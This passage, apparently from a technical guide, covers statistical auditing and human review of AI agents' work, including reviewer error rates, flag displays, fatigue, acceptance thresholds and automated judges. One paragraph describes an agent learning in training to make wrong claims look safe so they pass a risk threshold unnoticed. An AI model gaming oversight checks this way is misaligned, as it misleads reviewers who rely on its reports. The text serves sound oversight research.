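All these estimates assume that a check settles whether an item is right. Koomullil's three readers all agreed on whether a text was about research for only 77% of the texts. His estimated total differed by up to $3.93 billion depending on whose labels he used, which is 2.7 times the width of the interval for sampling error. A larger sample would not have removed that difference. The readers later discussed the texts they had labeled differently and agreed on an answer for each.

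False alarms are a particular problem when errors are rare. Suppose reviewers miss 30% of errors and wrongly reject 1% of correct claims. Of the 920 unflagged claims, 2.2% are wrong, but reviewers checking a random sample would report errors in about 2.5% of the claims they checked (0.7 × 2.2% + 0.01 × 97.8%). About two fifths of the reported errors would be false alarms. Even if every claim were right, reviewers would report errors in 1% of them.

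Choi and colleagues show that a team can correct for its reviewers' mistakes if it knows how often they make each kind. Here, reviewers reject 70% of wrong claims and 1% of right ones, so the team would subtract 1 point from the reported rate and divide by 0.69, the difference between those two rates. This recovers the true 2.2%, but it makes the margin of error about 1.4 times as wide, or wider if the reviewers' error rates are uncertain. A simpler precaution is to have a second person check every error reported in the random sample, which takes little time because there are few. This removes most false alarms but does not catch missed errors.

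### Audits that can stop at any time

The intervals so far assume that the team fixes the number of checks in advance, but people often look at results as they come in and are tempted to stop when they look good. Suppose a team accepts a large body of work once it gets 100 clean checks in a row, because the rule of three then puts the error rate below 3%. Work with an error rate of exactly 3% passes this test about 5% of the time. If the team draws a new sample whenever it finds an error, up to five samples in total, the same work passes about 22% of the time.

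A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It gives an interval after every check, and there is a 95% chance that they all contain the true value, however many there are. So the team can look at the interval as often as it likes and stop whenever it is narrow enough.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a series of bets. A bettor starts with $1 and, before each random check, stakes half their money on the claim being right. The odds are set to be fair if exactly 3% of claims are wrong, so a right claim increases the money by about 1.5% and a wrong one halves it. If the true error rate is 3% or higher, the bettor can't expect to make a profit, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the money reaches $20, the team can rule out an error rate of 3% or more with 95% confidence.

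Reaching $20 takes 196 clean checks, plus about 45 more for each error. A bettor who staked everything each time would need only 99, as in the rule of three, but would lose all the money after a single error. Repeating the exercise for every possible error rate shows which rates the checks have not yet ruled out, and those rates form the interval.

*RiLACS* (2021) uses confidence sequences in election audits, where officials examine randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence for the reported result. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar and Xu, 2023) combines confidence sequences with sampling by value to estimate what share of the money in a set of transactions is misstated. The method can use AI predictions of which transactions are wrong, and it stops relying on them if they turn out to be uninformative.

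*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for AI output that arrives item by item. Several cheap AI judges first assess each new item. The method uses their assessments and all earlier results to set the chance of a human check, which never falls below a fixed minimum, and then decides at random whether to request the check. It weights each human result in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. The method's statistical guarantee depends on this random selection, not on the accuracy of the judges. In simulations, the guarantee held even when all the judges failed together on about 8% of items.

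Gao and colleagues used the method to measure how often an AI model agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better, in data from the website Chatbot Arena. The method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide, while the best existing method needed about 1,100.

Using the judges' own doubts to choose items did not explain this kind of saving. In a simulation, checking items where the judges were undecided was about as efficient as checking at random, and checking items where they disagreed with each other was much less efficient. Learning from past human labels which items had the least predictable answers worked better.

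An interval that allows a team to stop at any time is wider than one calculated only at the end. In the same simulation, with a target of about 2,000 human labels, the widths were 5.4 and 3.4 points. A team that always checks the same number of items should therefore use an ordinary interval. The method also assumes that the human labels are correct and that the work keeps the same character throughout, so a team should start a new audit whenever it changes the agent's model or gives the agent a different kind of task.

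## Presenting flags to human reviewers

A flag can direct a reviewer's attention to an error, but it can also make everything without a flag look safe. Flags can lose their effect after too many false alarms.

Suppose reviewers skim the whole 1,000-claim report. Without flags, they recognise 70% of its 50 errors, or 35. With flags, they check the 80 flagged claims closely and recognise 27 of the 30 errors there, but they read the rest less carefully and recognise only 6 of the 20 unflagged errors, so the total falls to 33. Some of this drop in care is reasonable, because unflagged claims are less often wrong. In this example, the flags make the review worse if reviewers recognise fewer than 8 of the 20 unflagged errors.

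In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs, sometimes starting from a language model's review. When they had one, they tended to concentrate on the places it pointed to instead of searching the rest of the code. They found more minor issues than developers working alone, but no more serious ones, and they saved no time.

### Evidence from mammography

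Breast screening has a longer record of people working with software flags. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a radiologist decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2015 study of 271 radiologists and more than 300,000 patients, which found no benefit from CAD. Radiologists detected a smaller share of cancers with the software than without it.

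Over-reliance is one possible reason. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) describe earlier research in which accurate marks helped people find cancers, but when the software was wrong, people missed more cancers and raised more false alarms. Marks drawn on the image might make this worse by capturing attention, so Patterson and Kunar tested a written message beside the image instead. Changing the message affected how well people detected cancer.

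In a smaller study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms, including 31 from women whose cancer was found only after a clear screening result. With CAD, they identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2% without it, but they also recalled healthy patients in 23.9% of readings, up from 16.9%.

These two changes largely cancel out. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to say yes. It measures ability as

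d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For these radiologists, d′ is about 0.5 both with and without the software. They seem mainly to have become readier to recall patients, which they could have done without CAD. The software had marked 82% of the healthy cases, so a mark was weak evidence of cancer.

Screening mammograms is similar to reviewing self-flagged work in that both involve searching for rare problems with software that misses some of them. Cancers are even rarer than the errors in the example, at under 1% of screening cases according to *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*. But a radiologist examines every mammogram, whereas most unflagged claims go unread, so false assurance is harmful mainly when reviewers check the random sample and when they decide whether to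 accept the rest.

A good flag also comes with a reason and a quick test, which a mark on a mammogram usually lacks. These could help when a reader notices something abnormal but wrongly dismisses it, which the same study describes as another cause of missed cancers. Unlike CAD software, though, a self-flagging agent made the errors it fails to flag, and it may have written them up confidently. The mammography evidence is therefore a good reason to expect reviewers to rely too much on flags, but a poor guide to how large the effect will be.

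Telling reviewers how accurate the flags are may only partly help. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, radiologists took the software's false-alarm rate into account when it reported cancer, but not when it reported no cancer. For unflagged items, it makes sense to tell reviewers the error rate among those items directly, since that is the most useful figure. In the example, about 1 unflagged claim in 46 is wrong.

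### Marking words, reasoning steps or the whole answer

An interface can show doubt about a whole answer, each step of an argument or single words. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared these levels in an experiment with 192 people in the US, none of whom worked in medicine. Each participant answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, each after reading an answer from GPT-4o mini, now an old model. Four of its answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

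The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 48. One group saw the answer with no marks, and another saw a single bar showing the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage (the relation level). The last group saw words shaded in red according to their token probabilities.

| | No marks | Whole answer | By relation | By token |
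|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Gave the right answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Token-level marks significantly raised agreement with the AI. The increase was about 6 percentage points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so the marks made its answers more persuasive without helping people detect errors. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the marks reassure readers, because a few red words may make all the others look reliable. Some participants used the shading as a guide to what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

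Relation-level marks reduced outside checking. With the marks, participants opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without them, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They did not agree with the AI more often, and they were less confident in their own answers. The researchers suspect that participants studied the diagram instead of checking the facts.

That is a particular risk for self-flagging, because a list of claims, each with a probability, resembles the relation-level display. A reviewer might treat a 4% chance of error as the result of a check. One precaution is to let reviewers mark an item as checked only after they have opened its evidence and recorded what they found.

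None of the displays significantly changed the share of right answers. The questions may have been too hard for the participants. One participant reported careful web searches and high confidence but got only half the answers right. The model's uncertainty scores were also uncalibrated. Each level of detail used a different display and a partly different way of estimating uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences. Experts with better flags could respond differently.

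### What readers need besides a highlight

Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, tested something closer to a spot-check by asking 18 people aged 18 to 26 to make up to five checks on a long AI answer before passing it to a teammate. Each person did this once with a plain interface, which labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support, and once with U-Lens. U-Lens marks specific phrases, ranks them, explains what may be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. Both interfaces used the same separately trained scoring model, so the AI that wrote the answer was not flagging its own weak points.

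Participants used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on text that contained no error when they had the plain labels, compared with 0.13 when they had U-Lens. With U-Lens, they also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29 and found the task less demanding.

Participants did not always recognise an error when directed to it. They judged 72.5% of the statements they checked correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% with the plain labels, a difference that could be due to chance. If they judged wrong and right statements equally well, they recognised about 3.5 errors with U-Lens and 2.0 with the plain labels. Most of that gain would come from checking more of the wrong statements.

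Readers wanted a reason for each mark. Seventeen of the 18 said the explanations helped them see what was in question, and one complained about the plain labels: "You say this sentence is low-confidence, but what exactly are you questioning?" Sixteen used the ranking, scores or highlights to decide where to start. Readers followed the main suggested action in only 43 of 90 checks, but ten said the suggestions helped them phrase a question or know what to look for on a web page.

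Eight participants found the explanations too long or repetitive. In earlier interviews, people had asked to see a few of the most doubtful points first, with details on request. A flag could therefore show its rank, a one-line reason and the quickest test, with the rest available on a click.

By focusing on marked text, participants could miss errors elsewhere. One said of a possible error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another spent extra time searching the unmarked text for anything the system had left out. Mei and colleagues did not report how many errors people missed in unmarked text.

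### Working with an AI critic

Explanations can also be wrong. Saunders and colleagues found that AI critiques helped people spot flaws in summaries, and OpenAI then tried the idea on programs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to quote doubtful code and say what was wrong with it. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone.

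CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors working with it included fewer of these in their reviews than CriticGPT did alone, but more than contractors working without it. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. As with the 29 developers, the AI review seems to have limited where the contractors looked. McAleese and colleagues also found that longer critiques were more likely to include a given real bug, but also more likely to include a false one.

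Newer systems let the reviewer question the critic. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that saves a record of every step, and separate audit agents that search those records and answer questions about them. The researchers took 50 claims from a report on classifying stars and corrupted 25, for example by inflating a result or removing a caveat. An audit agent using GPT-5.6 Sol identified the corrupted claims with an F1 of 0.965, compared with 0.268 without the records.

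If the auditor's precision and recall were both 96.5% in this test, where half the claims were wrong, its precision would fall to about 59% in work where only 5% of claims are wrong. That would still be well above the 37.5% in the 1,000-claim example.

Queen and colleagues then tested whether an audit agent helps human reviewers. They gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour each to review an AI-written paper with 36 planted errors. Four had only the paper and the code, while the other four also had the research records and an audit agent. The first group found one planted error in total, an average of 0.25 per person. The second group averaged 3.50 per person.

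A sample of eight reviewers can show that a difference exists only if the difference is large. There are 70 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four, so if the tools made no difference, the four best reviewers would all be in the audit group 1 time in 70. The size of the effect is much less certain. Queen and colleagues report that the audit group found 14 times as many errors as the code group, but if the code group had found one more, the ratio would have been seven.

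The experiment also can't show that the benefit came from the audit agent itself. The code group had no access to the records and was not allowed to use AI tools, so an ordinary chatbot might have provided much of the same benefit. Even the audit group missed over 90% of the planted errors. Of the 33 problems its members reported, 19 matched no planted error and could have been real faults in the paper or false alarms. In one session, a participant pointed to a figure that contradicted the audit agent, which then withdrew its complaint.

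### Fatigue and loss of skill

These experiments lasted minutes or hours, but a team may review an agent's work for years. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people gradually get worse at supervising AI as they do it. Reviewers who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue. They also lose skill because they no longer do the work themselves. Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of skill in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare case that needs a person.

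Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work, a tired reviewer's approvals reward the agent for confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries make careful review less likely, so the next round of training uses even poorer judgements.

This is a position paper, and the feedback loop is a hypothesis. Some of the evidence for skill loss comes from users' self-reports and early studies of tasks such as essay writing. The paper rejects the objection that people will adapt as they did to search engines, because a user judges a search result after receiving it but must authorise an agent's actions as the work proceeds. That argument applies less to reviewing a finished report. Skill loss could still be a serious problem there, since someone who reads only doubtful fragments gets little practice at judging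 a whole piece of work. Some U-Lens users complained of a fragmented understanding after only one session.

The paper's remedies include breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. It also recommends that reviewers not benefit from approving the work, and that managers drop targets that reward speed over scrutiny. A team can watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. The paper also proposes two new measures: whether reviewers still ask for more evidence when the stakes rise, and whether the agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire.

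### Judging before seeing the flag

To avoid anchoring on the AI's opinion, a reviewer can record a verdict on an item before seeing what the agent said about it. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier research supporting this method. They also note early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at a Swedish company generally preferred an AI review shown at the start to one they could request. The study reported which option developers liked, which may not be the one that helps them find the most errors.

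For self-flagging, reviewers would first see the item and its evidence and give a verdict, then see the flag and have a chance to change that verdict. Keeping both verdicts would show how often reviewers fix a mistake after seeing a flag and how often they make one. But the first step withholds the reason and the suggested test, which U-Lens users found valuable, so the method probably suits a few important items better than a long queue. None of the studies above tested this method on an agent's flags about its own work.

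### Mixing in unflagged items

Hiding the flag achieves little if reviewers know that every item in the queue has one. A team can mix the random sample of unflagged claims into the same queue and remove the labels. This also helps keep the estimate of missed errors from being too low. If reviewers looked less carefully at claims they knew to be unflagged and recognised only half the errors among them, the agent's 20 missed errors would be estimated as 10, and its recall would appear to be 75% instead of 60%.

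There is some evidence for checking unflagged items but little for hiding from reviewers which ones they are. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of food-assistance payments in the US. When the AI flagged a smaller share of the errors it could detect, checking only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their error target, and adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that number to 25. Flagged cases got no second review, so any error the first reviewer failed to correct remained. It may therefore be worth having a second person recheck a few flagged items that the first reviewer passed.

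The simulation did not test how people respond to labels. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) comes closer, with an eye-tracking experiment in which some reviewers saw code labelled as AI-generated and others saw the same code without the label. Reviewers who saw the label spent more time on the code but did not examine it more closely. However, the label indicated only that the code was AI-generated, not that it might contain an error.

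### Limiting flags per session

Flagging more claims can lead to fewer corrections. One agent in the earlier examples flagged 80 claims, of which 30 were wrong, and another flagged 200, of which 40 were wrong. If reviewers recognise 90% of the errors in the short list, they find 27. To find as many in the long list, they have to recognise 67.5% of its errors while reading two and a half times as many claims.

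*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models this trade-off by assuming that each request makes a reviewer more likely to approve without thinking. In the model, the safest number of requests is lower than the number needed to review everything. The model used real data on risky actions but no human reviewers, so a team can't use it to set its own limit. A team could find its limit by recording when in a session reviewers start to catch a smaller share of planted errors, and then end sessions before that point.

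### Planting errors to measure attention

Planted errors are the best-tested of these four practices, at least as a measuring tool. The studies of CriticGPT and DiscoveryAgent used them to measure how much human reviewers miss. Mitchell and colleagues propose using them in routine work too, so that a missed error triggers a break, a change of task or retraining. The studies above don't test whether that improves later reviews.

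A single session gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the 95% interval runs from 48% to 85%, so a team should combine many sessions before drawing conclusions about anyone. It also helps to plant comparable errors in flagged and unflagged items. If reviewers who can see the flags catch 80% of the planted errors in flagged items but only 40% in unflagged ones, the absence of a flag is probably giving them false assurance.

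Planted errors take up part of the review budget. Mitchell and colleagues warn that they are also a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could reuse the results to judge performance. Reviewers might then focus on the planted errors and neglect the real ones. Reporting results for the whole team would reduce that pressure and still show when sessions are too long or flags are drawing attention away from everything else.

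## Accepting work without human review as volume grows

Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 reports a year like the one in the example, containing a million claims in total, of which 50,000 are wrong. Reviewers can estimate the overall error rate to within 1 percentage point with about 1,800 random checks, which take 300 hours at ten minutes each. Finding the errors takes far longer. Checking the 80,000 claims the agent flags would take more than 13,000 hours and would miss the 20,000 errors among the claims it did not flag.

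The sample needed to estimate the error rate stays the same size only if the tolerable rate does. An organisation that can accept 100 serious errors a year can tolerate one in every 1,000 claims if it handles 100,000 claims a year, but only one in every 10,000 if it handles a million. By the rule of three, the number of claims it must check without finding a serious error rises from about 3,000 to 30,000, in proportion to the volume.

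As an agent makes fewer errors, measuring its error rate takes more checks. Estimating the rate to within a fifth of its value takes about 1,800 random checks when 5% of claims are wrong, but about 96,000 when 0.1% are.

### Setting an acceptance threshold

If people can't read most of the work, someone has to decide which parts may go unread. A team can set an acceptance threshold, a risk score below which it accepts work without reading it.

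Agents are often overconfident, so a round-number cutoff, such as a 10% chance of error, may be unreliable. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) tested fixed cutoffs on labels that GPT-4o, now an old model, had given to three collections of texts. When people labelled every text on which the model's stated uncertainty was 10% or more, the final error rate was 3.0% for the political bias of news articles but 10.1% for headlines about global warming. A 5% cutoff kept errors to 0.1% on a set of possible misinformation, but people had to label over 97% of the texts.

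A safer threshold comes from checked work:

1. Before seeing any results, the team sets the highest error rate it will tolerate and the chance it will take of exceeding that rate.
2. A model gives every item a risk score, and the team lists some candidate thresholds.
3. People check a random sample of all the items, including those that look safe, without seeing the scores.
4. For each candidate threshold, the team counts the sampled items it would accept and the errors among them, and calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate.
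5. Starting with the strictest threshold, the team moves to more permissive ones until the bound exceeds the limit. It uses the last threshold that passed, and people read everything above it.

The Clopper–Pearson bound allows for the possibility that a sample contains unusually few errors by chance. If m sampled items pass a threshold and w of them are wrong, the bound is the error rate at which a sample of m would contain w or fewer errors only 5% of the time.

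Suppose an agent makes 100,000 claims, and people check 1,000 at random and find 50 errors. The team will tolerate an error rate of up to 2% and a 5% chance of exceeding it.

| Share of claims accepted | Accepted claims in the sample | Errors among them | Upper bound among accepted claims | Upper bound across all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 400 | 2 | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 600 | 5 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
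| 80% | 800 | 12 | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 92% | 920 | 20 | 3.1% | 2.9% |

If the 2% limit applies only to the accepted claims, the team can accept 60% of them, and people have to read the other 40,000. If it applies to all 100,000 claims, including those that people have read and corrected, the team can accept 80%, and people have to read 20,000.

Trying several thresholds in order does not weaken the guarantee. The team can end up with an unsafe threshold only if the strictest unsafe one passes by mistake, and the chance of that is at most 5%. A team that tests all the thresholds and then picks one has to use a stricter bound, such as 5% divided by the number of thresholds.

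More calibration checks can reduce how much people have to read. Accepting 80% of the sampled claims gave an error rate of 1.5%, but the 800 accepted claims were too few to rule out a rate above 2%. If people checked 5,000 claims and found errors in the same proportions, the upper bound on the error rate would fall to about 1.9%. The extra 4,000 checks would spare them from reading 20,000 claims.

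### Errors across all work and among accepted items

Candès and colleagues use a bound across all the work. It can look reassuring while the accepted part is poor, because correct human labels dilute the errors. GPT-4o's labels for political bias were wrong 37.7% of the time. With a 5% limit, the method accepted an average of 13.8% of the labels unread, and in 95% of runs no more than 4.1% of all labels were wrong. All those errors were in the accepted part. At the average share accepted, a 4.1% overall error rate would mean that about 30% of the accepted labels were wrong. (The real figure may be lower, because runs with more errors probably accepted more labels too.)

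A bound across all the work is suitable for a data set that people will only use as a whole, for example to follow a trend. If someone may act on a single accepted claim, the team needs a bound among accepted items. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) calculates such a bound with the Clopper–Pearson formula.

A bound on the error rate across all the work also depends on how well people correct what they read. In the example, the 200 sampled claims above the 80% threshold contain 38 errors. If reviewers miss 30% of them, about 11 remain. These and the 12 errors accepted without review bring the overall error rate to 2.3%, above the limit.

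*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) offers a weaker guarantee, which limits the average error rate among accepted labels over many repetitions. Its method accepts a new label only if the model's uncertainty about it is unusually low compared with the model's uncertainty about labels that people have found to be wrong. On hard maths problems with a 5% limit, 4.7% of accepted answers were wrong, compared with 11.3% for a rival method. But an average of 5% allows some batches to reach 9% if others stay near 1%, so the guarantee gives less protection to a team with one large batch.

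### How much work can pass

No threshold can make poor work good enough to accept in bulk. If b is the base rate of errors and t the limit among accepted items, Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that people have to take at least

(b − t) / (1 − t)

of the items whenever b is above t. This is the share they would have to remove if a perfect score put every wrong item at the top of the list. In the example it is only 3.1%, far below the 40% they have to read, because the scores are imperfect and the sample is small. For one set of short factual questions that Kotte's models got wrong 80% of the time, a 10% limit would send at least 78% of the answers to people.

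Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, task, score and error limit, using models that were small or are now old. At limits of 20% or less, the best of three methods for calculating the bound produced a usable threshold in only 80 of them. A team can avoid a futile search for a threshold by measuring the base rate first.

Stricter error limits also need more checked work. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested PriceCheck, a system that decides whether to release an answer to a maths problem, for instance by solving the problem again and checking whether the answers agree. About 4% of the 2,326 answers were wrong. With an error limit of 1.5%, PriceCheck found a usable rule in all 15 tests and released 76% of answers on average. With a limit of 0.5%, it found one in only five tests.

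This is partly because PriceCheck chooses among 23 rules, so each has to pass at a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/23. Even with no errors, a rule needs 406 accepted answers to pass at the 1.5% limit and 1,224 at the 0.5% limit. Ten of the tests used only about half of the answers for calibration, too few to meet the 0.5% limit even without errors.

The model's own confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones better than chance, but no confidence threshold passed at any limit up to 2%.

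### Automating the evaluation of agents

Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, applied a bound among decided items to judging whether an agent completed its task, which people often do by reading the record of its work. They trained a small language model to score each record for the chance of success. Very low scores count as failures and very high scores as successes, and people read the records in between.

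With errors limited to 10% of automatic decisions, at 95% confidence, the judge could replace human review for 30% of customer-service records and 59% of web-task records. At six minutes a record, that saves about 30 and 59 hours of reading per 1,000 records, respectively. On tasks held back for testing, about 1% of the automatic decisions were wrong for customer service and 3% for web tasks.

All of these decisions were rejections. At the 10% limit, Gan and colleagues could not certify automatic acceptance on any of their seven collections of tasks. At 20%, they could certify it on one collection, for 27% of its records. Their method therefore mostly saves people from reading failures and gives little support for leaving apparently successful work unread. If only 5% of items are wrong, as in the 1,000-claim report, there is little to reject, so the method would save little reading.

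The guarantee also has to account for items that tend to succeed or fail together, such as repeated attempts at the same task. One collection had 520 records but only 13 tasks, and contained about as much information as 30 unrelated records. In another collection, a threshold that automated 98% of decisions met a 20% error limit under the standard calculation, which treats every record as independent. When Gan and colleagues redrew the set of tasks at random many times, the error rate exceeded the limit in 17.5% of the draws, instead of the guaranteed 5%.

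Their own method uses this redrawing to choose the threshold. It repeatedly draws whole tasks, recalculates the error rate for each candidate threshold, and approves a threshold only if almost all of its error rates are below the limit. A team that reviews reports could do the same with groups of claims that share a source, such as the 15 claims from one misread table.

This guarantee is approximate when there are few tasks. It held in simulations with as few as 20 tasks. The naive calculation also did well in those simulations, so the evidence against it comes from the real collection. Two alternatives with exact guarantees certified nothing on any of the seven collections.

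The method also fails if the judge can't see what makes work wrong. Hidden tests decided whether the code repairs in 899 records were right, but the records did not show those tests, so the judge could not replace human review for any of these repairs. A larger model does not always solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol could replace human review for 70% of the web records but for none of the customer-service records.

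Rescaling all the scores in the same way doesn't help because it keeps their order, but correcting them separately for different groups of items can change the order between groups. When Candès and colleagues corrected GPT-4o's scores separately for five groups of news sources, the share of labels they could accept without human review rose from 13.7% to 16.7%. Learning which of two models to trust on each article, and how much, raised the share to 41.6%, compared with 13.8% for GPT-4o alone and 8.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone.

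A team can get a rough idea of the possible savings before training a judge. Across their seven collections, Gan and colleagues found that the share of records a judge could reject automatically at the 10% limit was close to

1.08 × (share of failures) × (2 × AUROC − 1) − 0.05,

where AUROC is that of the untrained judge. For the customer-service tasks, with 52% failures and an AUROC of 0.80, this gives 29%. Seven collections are few, so a team should treat the formula as a first guess.

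### Recalibrating after a change

An acceptance threshold, like recalibrated probabilities, is safe only for work that resembles the sample people checked. A new model or a new kind of task may make errors more common or introduce errors that the score does not detect.

Kotte set thresholds on one data set and applied them to another that posed the same kind of task. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 cases. Continually adjusting the threshold in response to observed errors did no better, because the models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new items and almost everything would have needed human review. When the work changed gradually, continual adjustment cut the share of cases that exceeded the limit from 60% to 4%.

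Training an agent to get low risk scores is especially dangerous, because it can learn to make wrong work look safe. In the earlier example, the team accepts 60% of claims, and the sample contains 5 errors below the threshold and 45 above it. If the agent learns in training to write up 15 of those 45 so convincingly that they score below the threshold, the team accepts 615 of every 1,000 claims, and 20 of them are wrong. The error rate among accepted claims rises from 0.8% to 3.3%, but a team watching only the share accepted would not notice, because that share rises only from 60% to 61.5%.

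To recalibrate, a team should freeze the agent's model, instructions and scoring method, draw a random sample from the new work, and repeat the five steps. Until then, people should go back to reading the items that the old threshold would have accepted, or at least those where an error would be serious.

The new sample has to include both accepted and withheld items. Kotte proves that a method that gets feedback only on accepted items cannot guarantee the error rate under arbitrary changes unless it accepts nothing. A monitor that also got feedback on withheld items stayed within the limit in all 16 cases by withholding whatever it could not certify. In human review, feedback is usually missing for the accepted items instead, because people read only the withheld ones.

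Human labels used for calibration should also stay out of training. Gan and colleagues let their judge learn from its own certified decisions, but always recalculated the threshold on human-labelled tasks the judge had not trained on. On the web tasks, a second round of this training cut the share it could automate from 59% to 47%, although few of the labels it learned from were wrong. The 175 calibration records were too few to reveal the drop and showed an improvement instead.

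The time spent on recalibration depends on how often the system changes and hardly at all on how much work it produces. Checking 1,000 claims at ten minutes each takes about 167 hours. That is little time if the threshold then covers a million claims, but a team with 5,000 claims a month and a new model every month would spend a fifth as long on calibration as it would take to check every claim.

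### Automated judges as a middle layer

A judge can also check the agent's answers before they reach human reviewers. In Badshah and colleagues' system, a judge first decides from its own knowledge whether an answer is right. If it is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still too uncertain, it passes the answer to a person. The team chooses the two uncertainty thresholds together so that the error limit covers all the verdicts the judge gives. With a 20% error limit on a set of trivia questions, one small judge settled about 45% of cases without a search.

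The system tries many pairs of thresholds, so its guarantee for the chosen pair requires a stricter bound that corrects for the number of pairs tried. Badshah and colleagues report results with this correction separately from their main results.

Judges might also reduce the number of human checks needed to estimate an error rate. People would check a sample to measure how often the judge is wrong, and the judge would assess everything else. The team would then correct the judge's total the same way it corrects for human reviewers' mistakes. In October 2026, Choi and colleagues calculated whether this takes fewer human labels than checking a random sample directly. They had eight models judge one another's answers, for a total of 56 pairs. Using the judge reduced the number of labels needed for only six pairs on MMLU-Pro, and for none on the image questions in MMMU-Pro.

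High accuracy was not enough, because a judge can be accurate by accepting most answers when most are right. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time. Judge A accepts 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, and its verdicts are correct 88% of the time. Judge B accepts 90% of the right answers and only 10% of the wrong ones, yet it is only slightly more accurate, at 90%.

The gap between the two acceptance rates is 55 points for A and 80 for B. The correction divides by this gap, so a small gap magnifies any uncertainty about how often the judge is wrong. If θ is the agent's accuracy, s the share of right answers the judge accepts and f the share of wrong ones, the number of labels needed for direct checking, divided by the number needed with the judge, is at best

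θ(1 − θ)(s − f)² / [θ√(s(1 − s)) + (1 − θ)√(f(1 − f))]².

This is 0.65 for A and 1.14 for B. Using A would take 53% more human labels than using no judge, while using B would take 12% fewer.

The real pairs show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it as a judge would take four times as many human labels. The best result, a saving of 31%, came from GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker and older model, but teams more often need to judge an agent about as capable as the judge.

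Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if the judge could assess unlimited answers at no cost and people could test it on the ideal mix of right and wrong answers. When errors are rare, finding enough wrong answers takes many checks. Choi and colleagues also calculated how much a human label must cost before each of the six pairs saves money, and the thresholds ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. A ten-minute check at $30 an hour costs $5, which is above the threshold for five of the six pairs.

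The comparison covers only one way of using a judge. The methods of Koomullil and of Gligorić and colleagues start from the human labels and use the model's verdicts to reduce the random error in them. With unlimited free verdicts, this approach can save at most a share of the human labels equal to the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 36% for judge A. A judge that wastes labels under one method can therefore save them under another. A judge that does not help estimate an error rate may also still be useful for ranking items.

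### Questioning the model

Acceptance thresholds limit the error rate over many items, so they offer little assurance when everything depends on one claim. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, propose that a person question the model about a single claim and check local details of its answers. The idea comes from interactive proofs in computer science, where a weak verifier tests statements from a powerful prover that may be false.

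Suppose a model reports that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before querying it, the organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. For each check, the organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If any check fails, the organiser rejects the schedule. Each passed check adds evidence, and the organiser accepts the schedule once the evidence reaches a level fixed in advance.

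Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person does so. A false claim then passes a round with a probability of at most

1 − c(1 − q).

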